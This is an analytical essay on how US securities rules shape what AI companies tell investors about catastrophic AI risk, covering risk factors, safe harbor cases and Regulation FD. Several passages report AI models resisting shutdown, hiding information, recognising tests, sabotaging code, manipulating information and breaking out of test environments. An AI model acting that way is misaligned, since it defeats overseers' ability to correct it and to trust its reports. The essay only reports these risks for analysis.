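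Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of filings, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. They must organise the risks under headings and explain concisely how each one affects the company. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any business, and a company that lists them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

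Human extinction would threaten every company, but a frontier AI company's warning about it is specific to that company, and belongs in the main list, if it explains that the disaster could begin with the company's own products and that lawsuits or government restrictions after a smaller disaster would hurt it far more than they would hurt a supermarket chain. Such warnings are still rare. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called Anthropic's warning "an unusual type of disclosure", according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*.

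Adding another risk factor carries little downside for a company, whereas leaving one out can give investors grounds to sue. Risk factors also protect the company's forecasts, because an executive can meet a condition of the safe harbor by referring listeners to those in the latest 10-K. In 2020 the SEC tried to limit the resulting length of risk factor sections by requiring a summary when they exceed fifteen pages. Many companies kept the long version and added the summary, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026).

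These incentives encourage AI companies to put warnings about catastrophe in writing. A general counsel who wants to protect the company's revenue forecasts has good reason to add a paragraph on losing control of AI, even if the chief executive would rather not discuss the risk on television.

### When "could" should be "already has"

The main danger in a risk factor is warning that something might happen when it already has. The two leading cases concern personal data, and both come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the headquarters of Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI.

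In March 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. The company fixed the bug and did not disclose it. Alphabet, its parent, had told investors in its 10-K that privacy failures could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug that October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

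In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over the quarterly reports. The judges reasoned that a warning that describes risks only as future possibilities can mislead investors if some of those risks have already happened. Fixing the bug did not make it immaterial as a matter of law, given how much Alphabet's business depended on users' trust. The court dismissed the claims over vaguer statements about the company's commitment to privacy. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

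Facebook (now Meta) warned in its 10-K for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on Facebook users. When newspapers revealed the scale of the improper access in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell nearly 18% in about ten days. Facebook argued that its warning was accurate because the business had not yet suffered any harm when it filed the report. In *In re Facebook* (2023), a majority of the Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument, holding that the warning could mislead investors about the improper access itself, whether or not the business had been harmed yet. One judge dissented on this point because he read the warning as being about harm to the business, which had not yet happened.

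The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, heard argument in November 2024 and then dismissed it without a ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. Courts elsewhere need not follow it. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati treated risk factors as warnings about the future that do not indicate whether a risk has already materialised. The SEC had brought its own case over Facebook's warning, and the company settled it in 2019 for $100 million.

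These rulings make inaccurate warnings legally risky, but they give an AI company no reason to avoid accurate ones. If its lawyers worry about the word "could", they can add a sentence describing what has happened. The legal risk comes from leaving that sentence out, although including it may embarrass the company and lower its share price.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The 1995 safe harbor has not changed, and the official text of August 2025 records no amendments. Atkins has named litigation reform as a goal, but on 23 November 2026 A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported that the SEC had "yet to propose meaningful litigation reform". Congress has been working on a package of measures to help companies raise money, which includes looser rules for startups' promotional events and lighter accounting requirements for small crowdfunding offers, according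 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*. The SEC could change the rules on forecasts without Congress, since the statute allows it to create further exemptions and to lift the exclusion for initial public offerings by rule.

Atkins has concentrated on risk factors, complaining in a speech on 17 February 2026 that companies catalogue "nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). According to Goodwin, Atkins suggested two remedies. One is a shared list of common risks, published outside the annual report, that companies could refer to. The other is a new safe harbor for companies that do not discuss how they have been affected by widely publicised events that affect most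 companies. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* says it is uncertain how far such a safe harbor would protect companies against the SEC and private claims.

A shared list could easily include AI catastrophe. Every company would refer to the same paragraph, and investors would learn nothing about which ones were more exposed. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, made a similar objection about wars and natural disasters, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. It argued that investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do. In the same debate, Nasdaq asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors cover only the future. That would bring the rules closer to the Cincinnati court's view and weaken the investors' argument in the Alphabet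 and Facebook cases.

A formal SEC proposal from May 2026 could have a larger effect on the AI laboratories. It would let most companies omit risk factors from their 10-Ks and 10-Qs (Debevoise, 2026). The full requirements would apply only to companies that have filed regular reports for at least 60 months and whose shares held by outside investors are worth at least $2 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia would stay under the full rules. But the 60-month requirement would exempt even the largest newly public companies, so SpaceX could omit risk factors until at least mid-2031 and Anthropic until late 2031. A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027.

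Under *Macquarie*, investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5 merely because a company had omitted the subject. Both companies would still have to include risk factors whenever they registered new shares, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. They might also keep the warnings voluntarily to protect their forecasts. But the proposal would let two of the leading AI developers say less about risk in their annual reports just after going public. Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reported in late November that a wider revision of the risk disclosure rules was still to come.

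### Three sentences under the rules

If the chief executive of a listed AI company said in an interview that AI could cause catastrophe within ten years, her prediction would probably fall outside the statutory definition, because it does not describe the company's finances, plans or economic performance. It might count as an assumption if she used it to explain a revenue forecast. She hardly needs the safe harbor, though, because the statement is an opinion, and *Omnicare* protects her if she believes it and is not hiding facts that undercut it. *Omnicare*'s protection also applies to executives of private laboratories and to statements in a prospectus.

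An executive who publicly warns of a catastrophe "within ten years" would have a weaker defense if she privately expected it within two. Her warning would still be literally accurate, but an investor could argue that it misstated her real view.

"Our safeguards will hold" carries more legal risk. A judge could treat it as a forecast about the company's products, and then an investor would have to prove that the executive knew it was false. If she had pointed listeners to a filing that described how attackers might defeat the safeguards, the cautionary-language test could protect her too. But a judge might also read it as a claim that the safeguards work today, which the safe harbor does not cover. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbor does not protect statements of current fact mixed in with a forecast. If she said, "Our safeguards will hold, because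 they have passed every test", the second half would be a checkable claim about the past.

The same sentence carries more risk for an OpenAI executive, whom the safe harbor does not protect. An investor could win by showing extreme recklessness, for example that she had ignored a report describing how testers had broken through. The risk is greater still in an initial prospectus, because Section 11 does not require buyers to prove intent to deceive. The company would have to rely on the warnings around the sentence or on having had a reasonable basis for it.

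The last sentence, "Our models could act outside their instructions", sounds the most cautious. If the models have never done this, it is an ordinary risk factor and helps protect the company's forecasts. If they already have, the company is in the same position as Alphabet and Facebook. The sentence leads investors to think the danger is still hypothetical, and the safe harbor is little help because their complaint is about a past event.

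Materiality would then decide the case. A reasonable investor would not care that a model deleted the wrong file in a test, but probably would care that one broke into another company's computers. Anthropic disclosed incidents before it sold shares, and investors cannot easily claim to have been misled about events that a company has described to them. A company that has had a serious incident can write, "Our models have acted outside their instructions, including in an incident in July, and could do so again." This wording is more alarming than a warning that treats the risk as hypothetical, but it is legally safer.

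## Speaking to some investors and not others: Regulation FD and private companies

A listed company can break the law by telling favoured investors something true before it tells everyone else. Some companies used to give selected analysts and fund managers advance warning of their earnings. In August 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") to stop the practice, in a release titled *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*. The rule gives a chief executive a reason to watch what she says about catastrophic risk at dinner with fund managers, unless she tells the public the same thing.

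### What the rule requires

Regulation FD applies when a listed company, or someone speaking for it, discloses material nonpublic information about the company or its securities to certain kinds of listener. The company must then give the public the same information. The text in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* lists the listeners who trigger this duty:

- brokers and dealers, and the people associated with them, such as analysts at investment banks
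- investment advisers and large institutional money managers
- mutual funds, hedge funds and similar vehicles
- the company's own shareholders, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information

Speaking to journalists, customers or government officials does not trigger the duty unless they also belong to one of these groups. A company may speak privately to its lawyers, bankers and accountants, who owe it a duty of confidence, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The prospectus and investor meetings of a registered share offering are exempt too.

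The duty applies to companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, according to Deloitte's *Regulation FD*. Foreign companies that report as foreign private issuers are exempt, even if their shares trade in New York. Within a company, the rule covers directors, executive officers, investor-relations and public-relations staff, and any other employee or agent who regularly talks to investors or market professionals. An employee who leaks information in breach of a duty to the company does not count as speaking for it.

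Regulation FD therefore usually doesn't cover a safety researcher at Alphabet who mentions her p(doom) to a fund manager at a party, but Pichai would have to consider the rule in the same conversation. This may explain a little of why employees give such figures more freely than chief executives do, but only when investors are listening.

The deadline for informing the public depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knew that the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless about it, the disclosure is intentional and the company must inform the public at the same moment. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must inform the public as soon as is reasonably practicable. It has at most 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure, or until the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the general counsel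 learns of it at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday, the company has until 9 p.m. on Wednesday. If she learns of it at 9 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until trading opens on Monday morning. Companies usually file a Form 8-K, but they may use any other method reasonably designed to reach everyone.

Under the regulation, a company that misses the deadline for a disclosure required only by Regulation FD does not violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's anti-fraud rule. Shareholders cannot sue under Regulation FD itself either, so only the SEC can enforce it, by seeking fines, injunctions and cease-and-desist orders, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The firm adds that someone who passes inside information to a favoured investor may still face a tipping or insider trading case under Rule 10b-5.

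### How the rule works in practice

In April 2003 Kenneth Goldman, the finance chief of the software company Siebel Systems, spoke at two private events for institutional investors. He told them that business activity was "good" or "better" and that the pipeline of expected sales was "growing". Some attendees, and people they talked to, soon bought large amounts of Siebel shares. The SEC sued because Goldman's remarks were much more optimistic than what the company's founder, Thomas Siebel, had said in public that month.

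Daniels (2005), the federal judge in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc*, dismissed the case. Siebel had already published a forecast of higher revenue for the quarter, and he reasoned that investors could work out from it that the pipeline was growing. He criticised the SEC for parsing verb tenses, and wrote that officials may privately share "subjective general impressions" drawn from public information. He considered the burst of buying relevant, but held that it could not by itself make the remarks material.

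The case against AT&T concerned internal figures. In March 2016 the company learned that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates. According to the SEC, three investor-relations employees called analysts one at a time to get them to lower their estimates, and disclosed unpublished revenue and upgrade figures. AT&T then beat the lowered consensus by less than 1%. Its finance chief had said at a public conference that the decline in equipment sales might continue. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), a blog of the law firm Cooley, the judge found that this general remark did not come close to disclosing the figures that analysts later received.

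The judge called the evidence that the figures were material "overwhelming" but left it to a jury to decide whether the employees had known, or been reckless in not knowing, that they were disclosing material information. The case never went to trial. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, AT&T agreed in December 2022 to pay $6.25 million, the largest Regulation FD penalty up to that time, and the three employees paid $25,000 each, all without admitting the allegations. Mondaq (2022) reported that the SEC's enforcement director called the alleged conduct "precisely the type" that the SEC had designed the rule to prevent. The fine was trivial for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. The employees had more to fear, because they faced a public lawsuit for almost two years.

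AT&T had also argued that the rule violated the constitutional right to free speech, a question on which no court had ruled before. Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed, writing that Regulation FD "does not prohibit speech" and only requires a company to publish information it has already given to a selected few. He added that publishing it is simple and cheap. In rejecting the argument that the rule compels speech, he also noted that the case did not involve political speech or opinion. A chief executive's view on whether AI will kill people is much closer to political opinion than AT&T's upgrade rate was, so she would have a stronger constitutional defense than AT&T had.

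The Netflix case was about where a company may publish. In July 2012 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June, a record. The page had over 200,000 subscribers, including analysts and shareholders, but neither he nor Netflix had ever told investors to look there for company news. The shares were already rising that morning, and went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day.

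The SEC (2013) published a report on its investigation instead of bringing a case. It concluded that companies may use social media for such news if they tell investors in advance which channels they will use. Posting on an executive's personal page without that notice is unlikely to satisfy the rule, even if the page has a large following. The SEC also repeated that it did not intend Regulation FD to interfere with ordinary business communications or dealings with the press.

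Judging by two decades of enforcement, an executive has little reason to fear the SEC over a vague or gloomy opinion. Engelmayer observed that the agency had used the rule "relatively sparingly" and had signalled that it would not pursue close calls. But Siebel is one trial court's decision, so other judges need not follow it.

Company lawyers may be stricter than the SEC. When it proposed the rule, the agency acknowledged that company officials might become more cautious in unrehearsed conversations, because they would have to judge at once whether an answer was material. AT&T avoided the need for that judgment by training staff not to discuss any metric or number with analysts unless it was already public, whether or not it was material. Under the same policy, an executive could not privately give an analyst her p(doom), which is a number, unless the company had already published it.

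### One sentence in four settings

Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI company, who has never given a figure before, says, "I think there is a one-in-ten chance this ends in catastrophe." Regulation FD may not apply, because it covers only information about the company or its securities, and she is talking about AI in general. When the SEC adopted the rule, it listed seven kinds of information that are more likely to be material, including earnings, mergers, new products and changes in management. None of the seven resembles a forecast of catastrophe from AI.

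A careful lawyer would still worry that investors might read the sentence as a statement about the company's own models, or as a sign that the executive plans to slow down. For the rest of the example, we assume that a court would agree and treat the sentence as material information about the company.

When an executive speaks on a free podcast, almost anyone can hear her, but some listeners will be analysts and shareholders. In its Netflix report, the SEC took the view that a disclosure to any group that includes such people must meet Regulation FD's standard for reaching the public. A popular podcast probably has a better chance of meeting it than a personal Facebook page, particularly if news outlets report the remark. The company can remove the doubt by filing an 8-K that quotes her when the episode comes out. The recording session may be a bigger problem, because a host who manages an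 investment fund and publishes three days later has three days to trade. If he expressly promised confidentiality before the recording, that would solve the problem under Regulation FD, and he would risk an insider trading case if he traded anyway.

Regulation FD causes an executive the least trouble on an earnings call that the company has announced in advance and that anyone may listen to, because analysts hear her at the same time as everyone else. She would still have complied with the rule even if the shares fell 8% within minutes.

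She could break the rule by saying the sentence at the private dinner with fund managers. If she has already published the figure, she can repeat it to her guests in different words, because Siebel allows private remarks that convey the same information as public ones. If she has not, she can argue that it is only a general impression drawn from public facts. If that argument fails and she realised the number was material, the company is in breach unless it published the number at the same moment. If she sincerely thought it was a harmless opinion, the company has until the deadline for unintentional disclosures to publish it. If her guests sold their shares straight after the dinner, that would count against her, but under Siebel it would not be conclusive.

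Anyone can watch an open congressional hearing, and Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to lawmakers unless, for example, they own the company's shares and are likely to trade on what they hear. A closed briefing would mostly fall outside the rule for the same reason, although the STOCK Act of 2012 separately prohibits members of Congress from trading on nonpublic information they learn through their work. Testifying also creates legal pressure to be candid, because an executive who deliberately understates her estimate of the risk under oath commits perjury.

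The company's duties become clearer if the executive adds, "and we have postponed our next model because it failed a safety test." This is information about the company that investors would probably consider important.

| Setting | What the company must do about the postponement |
|---|---|
| Podcast | Publish it, for example in an 8-K, no later than the episode's release |
| Earnings call | Nothing more, if it announced the call and let anyone listen |
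| Private dinner | Publish it at the same time if she tells her guests deliberately, or by the deadline if she lets it slip; nothing if every guest has agreed to confidentiality |
| Open congressional hearing | File an 8-K at the same time to be safe, since investors may not be watching the hearing |
| Closed congressional briefing | Usually nothing, unless a shareholder who may trade is present |

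She can state the figure and the postponement in all of these settings if the company releases them to everyone at the same time. An executive who declines to discuss catastrophe with fund managers in private can fairly cite Regulation FD. If she cites it as her reason for never giving her view in public, she has misunderstood the rule or is using it as an excuse. Filing an 8-K does not protect her from a falling share price or a lawsuit over earlier reassurances, but those risks do not come from Regulation FD.

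### What private laboratories tell investors

Regulation FD does not bind OpenAI, which can lawfully tell one investor about a safety problem without telling another. Anthropic had the same freedom until its listing in November 2026. Under the Netflix reasoning, Amodei now has to consider where he publishes company news as well as what it contains. His November essay, for example, gave a longer minimum for the training delay than the prospectus had. If the difference was material, the company had to disclose it in a way that reached all investors. But a judge following Siebel might well treat the two descriptions as the same information.

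Rule 10b-5 applied to both companies all along. If OpenAI told a fund that a model had passed its safety tests when it had failed them, the fund could sue. Because the fund dealt with OpenAI directly, it could show that it relied on what it heard more easily than most shareholders of private companies could. The fund would have a weaker complaint if OpenAI had only told a rival investor more, because under *Macquarie* it would have to show that the omission made something OpenAI did tell it misleading.

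Regulation FD also covers some information about private laboratories, through the listed companies that invest in them. Suppose that, before Anthropic's listing, an Amazon executive had told fund managers at a dinner that Anthropic's newest model had failed a safety test. Anthropic would have had no duty to publish anything, but Amazon might have, because its stake was large enough that the news could have been material to Amazon's shareholders.

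OpenAI published the best-known warning from a private laboratory to its investors on its own website. In 2023, on a page about its structure, the company cautioned that investors in its for-profit arm, OpenAI Global, LLC, could lose all their money. It advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. It also said that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised the for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation.

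This was an unusually blunt thing to tell investors, but it was about their money. The page contained no warning that AI might kill people or escape human control, and its remark about money would fit a world of great abundance as well as a ruined one. In May of the same year, Altman had signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On this evidence, OpenAI's investors learned nothing about catastrophic risk beyond what newspaper readers could have known.

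Less is known about what Anthropic told investors in person. In August 2026 its finance chief, Krishna Rao, was reportedly meeting potential investors in San Francisco and taking their questions ahead of the share offering. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed this from CNBC, which relied on anonymous sources. Anthropic had not replied to Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared. The only risk the article describes is public hostility to AI and its data centers, which CNBC's sources expected the prospectus to include as a key risk. Rao may also have taken questions about extinction or failed safety tests, but the article does not mention any.

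By late September, a draft of Anthropic's prospectus was circulating among investors, and Reuters and other news outlets had also seen it, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, so for about four weeks investors could read its warnings about catastrophic risk in full while the public depended on press reports. Regulation FD did not apply because Anthropic was still private. Separate rules on share offerings allow some private contact with large investors before a company publishes its offering documents.

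Their head start was short, and the draft probably taught them little about the danger itself. Anthropic wrote in it that its models might resist shutdown or hide information, and that models able to recognise a test limit the company's ability to assess their safety. Researchers had been discussing both problems in public, and Anthropic had published experiments in which its models sabotaged code and manipulated information. The draft described Anthropic's safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no spending figure. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out that Anthropic had given the public more detail earlier in September, when it announced that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July.

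Readers of the published prospectus disagreed about how frank it was. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Mills compared the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, compared it with the danger as he understands it and with Anthropic's usual message. His comparison is more useful for deciding whether investors heard more than the public, and it suggests that they heard somewhat less in writing.

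The published evidence cannot show whether investors have been told more about catastrophic risk than the public. A laboratory can share test results, incident reports or its founders' real estimates under a confidentiality agreement, and if it stays private, the law gives it no reason to publish them afterwards. An investor who learned of a failed safety test under such an agreement would breach it by disclosing the test.

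## What Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia tell investors about AI risk

Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all warn investors in their annual reports that AI could cause harm, but these warnings don't mention extinction or a loss of human control. They cover biased or illegal output, lawsuits, regulation and damage to the companies' reputations. All three companies have also published safety documents on their websites that deal with much worse outcomes, such as AI helping someone to build a biological weapon.

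### Harm to people as a cost to the company

Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 has about fifteen pages of risk factors, including one paragraph of about 400 words on harm from AI. According to its heading, problems with AI "may result in reputational or competitive harm or liability". The company lists flawed models, biased training data, offensive or inaccurate output, and chatbot companions that users come to depend on. It also writes that poor practices, by Microsoft or others, could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", but does not indicate how much harm. The paragraph ends with the effect on Microsoft's reputation, competitive position and finances.

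Microsoft uses the word "catastrophic" in its risk factors only for events such as a "major earthquake, weather event, cyberattack, terrorist attack, pandemic". AI safety researchers fear that AI could help people cause two of these, pandemics and cyberattacks. Microsoft tells investors that attackers use AI to work faster and on a larger scale, but it doesn't mention AI as a possible cause of a pandemic.

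Microsoft comes closest to discussing control of AI when it writes about agents. It says that people may have to oversee AI systems that act on their own, and that some of its AI products have already behaved in ways "inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". That phrase could describe a chatbot that insulted a customer or an agent that broke out of a test environment, and investors can't tell which.

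Alphabet says less about harm from AI, giving it about 200 words in its 10-K for 2025. The passage appears under risks to its industry, after the risks specific to the company. It lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors, "and other issues". Alphabet also warns that AI "may have broad effects on society" and that the company may not find every problem in advance. It says AI could harm human rights, privacy and employment, which could lead to lawsuits and closer regulation. The filing's first risk factor concerns losing advertisers. Advertising brought in more than 70% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025.

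Nvidia sells the chips that other companies use to train and run AI, along with some AI software. In its 10-K for the year to January 2025, it warned that AI products with unintended or controversial effects on society could damage its brand or make it legally liable. It treated severe misuse mainly as a reason for governments to restrict its sales, telling investors that concern about the misuse of AI had already led to limits on products used to train large language models and could lead to more. Nvidia has since filed a newer 10-K, so the current wording may differ. Another Nvidia risk factor, which the financial website TipRanks reproduces without a date, lists "the responsible use of AI" as one of eighteen areas of regulation.

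| Company and filing | Whose harm | How severe | Catastrophe, extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 10-K for the year to June 2026 | Individuals, customers, children, society; then Microsoft | Unstated | "Catastrophic" only for earthquakes, pandemics and similar events; extinction and loss of control absent from the risk factors |
| Alphabet, 10-K for 2025 | Users, minors, society; then Alphabet | "Broad effects", otherwise unstated | Absent from the passage on harm from AI |
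| Nvidia, 10-K for the year to January 2025 | Society; then Nvidia | Unstated | Absent from the passage on harm from AI |

By contrast, Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its 2026 prospectus, so the filing rules did not prevent the other companies from using such words.

### Changes since 2023

Alphabet's 10-K for 2022 covered the dangers of AI mostly in a brief sentence about ethical, legal and technological challenges. Its 10-K for 2023 had a separate passage on harm from AI, worded much like the current one. Microsoft has had such a passage since 2018, when it sold far less AI and ChatGPT did not exist.

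Microsoft has changed its wording more than Alphabet has. In 2023 it wrote that its reputation might suffer if its AI had unintended consequences. In 2026 it wrote that it had "experienced" such consequences and expected to "continue to experience" them. It also added the sentences on companions and on oversight of agents, and it now names "frontier model safety" as an area of regulation. In 2025 the passage still opened with a vision of AI that makes customers "more productive in their work and personal lives".

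A careful lawyer would recommend the move from "if" to "have experienced" after the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook over risks that the companies had described as hypothetical. Microsoft also opens its risk factors with a disclaimer that it gives past events only as examples, and that their presence or absence is not "a representation as to whether or not such matters have occurred". If a judge accepted the disclaimer, investors would find it harder to argue that a warning implied no such event had happened. A judge might give it little weight, though, if Microsoft had concealed a serious incident.

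Microsoft also states near the start of its risk factors that they "reflect our beliefs and opinions", which makes them easier to defend under *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court's decision on liability for sincere opinions.

Companies must also report material changes to their risk factors in their 10-Qs. Alphabet (2026) updated some of its risk factors in the 10-Q it signed on 22 July, including those on privacy law and on sales of its shares. In June it had set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion of new shares on the market, and it had sold another $10 billion privately to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. A company that sells registered shares normally makes its latest 10-K part of the registration statement, so Section 11's stricter rule on omissions applies to the 10-K. In 2026 Alphabet therefore had a legal reason to include any danger it thought investors would later call material,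 but it also had a financial reason to avoid alarming them. If its share price fell by 8%, it would have to issue about 9% more shares to raise the same $40 billion, which would further dilute existing shareholders.

### What the companies publish elsewhere

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In September 2025 the laboratory added harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Alphabet's passage for investors on harm from AI does not mention this kind of loss of control.

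Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. It covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and commits the company to pause developing and deploying a model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. In September 2026 Microsoft issued a draft policy on keeping its models under human control. The draft appeared after the 10-K, so it is fairer to compare the company's latest risk factors with the 2025 framework, which had been public for more than a year when Microsoft wrote them.

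The promise to pause matters to shareholders whatever they think of the risk of extinction. Microsoft says in its 10-K that it is spending on AI "in advance of fully developed revenue streams", and that governments may restrict advanced models for safety or national security reasons. Its risk factors do not discuss the chance that Microsoft might stop a model itself, which could leave expensive data centers underused. Under *Basic*, the importance of this possibility would depend on how likely a pause is and how much it would cost. Microsoft may think a pause too unlikely to mention, in which case the promise is worth less to the public than it appears to be.

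Nvidia published a Frontier AI Risk Assessment in 2025 that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Its sustainability report for the 2026 financial year has a section of about two pages called "Trustworthy AI", between the sections on its code of conduct and human rights. Nvidia has less reason than Alphabet or Microsoft to write about controlling a particular model, because most of its revenue comes from hardware for other companies' models.

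Alphabet and Microsoft both state in their 10-Ks that their website content is not part of their filings, so the frameworks fall outside the liability that attaches to a registration statement. But Rule 10b-5 still applies to a misleading statement on a website if investors rely on it. The frameworks also affect what counts as an omission, because materiality depends on the total mix of public information. An investor would struggle to argue that Alphabet hid the possibility of a model resisting shutdown when its own lab had published a document about it.

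Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia have each published a framework containing promises about tests and safeguards, but none has put a general warning about catastrophic risk in its 10-K. This weakens the claim that securities law keeps listed companies from discussing such risk. A plaintiff can compare a framework's promises with what the company did, but would find almost nothing to disprove in a general warning. If fear of securities suits had shaped the companies' choices, they should have preferred the warning.

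The companies are still only partly frank in these frameworks. They explain what they would do if a dangerous ability appeared, but they give no probability that their safeguards will fail. Microsoft's framework also grew out of a public commitment that leading AI companies made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so its contents partly reflect what the company had agreed to write. An investor can't learn from any of the frameworks what Pichai or Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, believes the odds are.

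### Why the 10-Ks are milder

Legal caution explains part of the difference. A company that describes a danger in detail has to keep the description accurate, which may mean disclosing incidents it would rather handle quietly. A sentence such as "our products could contribute to mass casualties" might also help someone suing over an injury show that the company foresaw the danger. But the frameworks already contain such admissions, so leaving the subject out of the 10-K protects the companies very little. Legal caution also gives companies a reason to include warnings, since these help protect their forecasts from lawsuits.

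In their risk factors, the companies have to describe what could make the investment lose value, so they present harm to society as the first step towards a lawsuit or a lost customer. Human extinction does not fit this format well, because it would also destroy every alternative investment.

This account does not cover disasters that most people would survive. If an AI model helped terrorists kill thousands of people, the developer could face enormous claims, and governments might halt the training of new models. Microsoft's shareholders would lose money on its data centers, and Nvidia's would lose money as its sales fell, even if Nvidia had done nothing wrong. Microsoft and Nvidia mention government restrictions but don't describe the kind of disaster most likely to cause them.

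The companies may also have judged such a disaster too unlikely to include. Alphabet and Microsoft own large businesses in advertising, office software and cloud computing, so even a ruinous accident with one model might cost them a smaller share of their value than it would cost a company that sells only frontier AI. A lawyer at either company could agree with everything in the safety frameworks and still conclude that the risk is not material to shareholders. That conclusion is about the company's finances, so the chief executive could still think the danger to humanity is either high or negligible.

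Habit probably matters as well. Microsoft and Nvidia both warn about the effect of AI on "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social, economic, or political issues", in wording that differs by one comma, and Alphabet uses the first four words of the same list. Microsoft was already using most of the phrase in 2018. Lawyers who draft risk factors commonly start from last year's text and look at what similar companies have written. Once wording has caused no trouble for several years, they have little reason to replace it with a paragraph on losing control of AI, and anyone who proposes one has to persuade the rest of the legal department. On this view, the 10-Ks are mild mostly because their standard wording dates from before the concern about losing control of AI.

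These explanations lead to different predictions. If the template is the main cause, warnings about catastrophe should spread through the 10-Ks filed in 2027, because Anthropic's prospectus gives other companies' lawyers new wording to copy. If Alphabet and Microsoft have considered the subject and judged it immaterial, their text should change little. A serious accident would force changes in either case, because the companies could no longer present the risk as hypothetical.

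### Thousands of filings

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, looked at whether such mildness is typical. They counted passages on AI risk in more than 30,000 10-Ks that over 7,000 companies filed over five years, and also read more closely what the companies had written. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024.

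Companies most often wrote about legal and competitive risks, such as breaking a new law or falling behind a rival that used AI better. They paid growing attention to what the researchers call societal risks, but that category covers cyberattacks, fraud, the technical limits of AI systems and similar matters, which are much milder than catastrophic risk as defined here. Many passages were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risks.

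A keyword search is a good way to measure how common such warnings are, because it can find mentions of AI in thousands of documents. But it can't show whether a company assessed the risk or copied the paragraph from a competitor. The jump to 43% therefore probably reflects a mix of real exposure to AI, SEC pressure for better disclosure, and imitation after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of the large American companies in that index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The 2025 figure covers filings up to August. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

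The 43% and 72% figures cover different groups of companies in different years, so the gap between them does not mean that disclosure rose sharply in a few months. The larger sample includes thousands of small companies, and many of them had little to do with AI in 2024. The Conference Board uses "material AI risk" for any company that lists AI among its risk factors, whether or not anyone has calculated a large expected loss. A bank worried about fraudsters with cloned voices and a laboratory worried about losing control of its own models would count equally.

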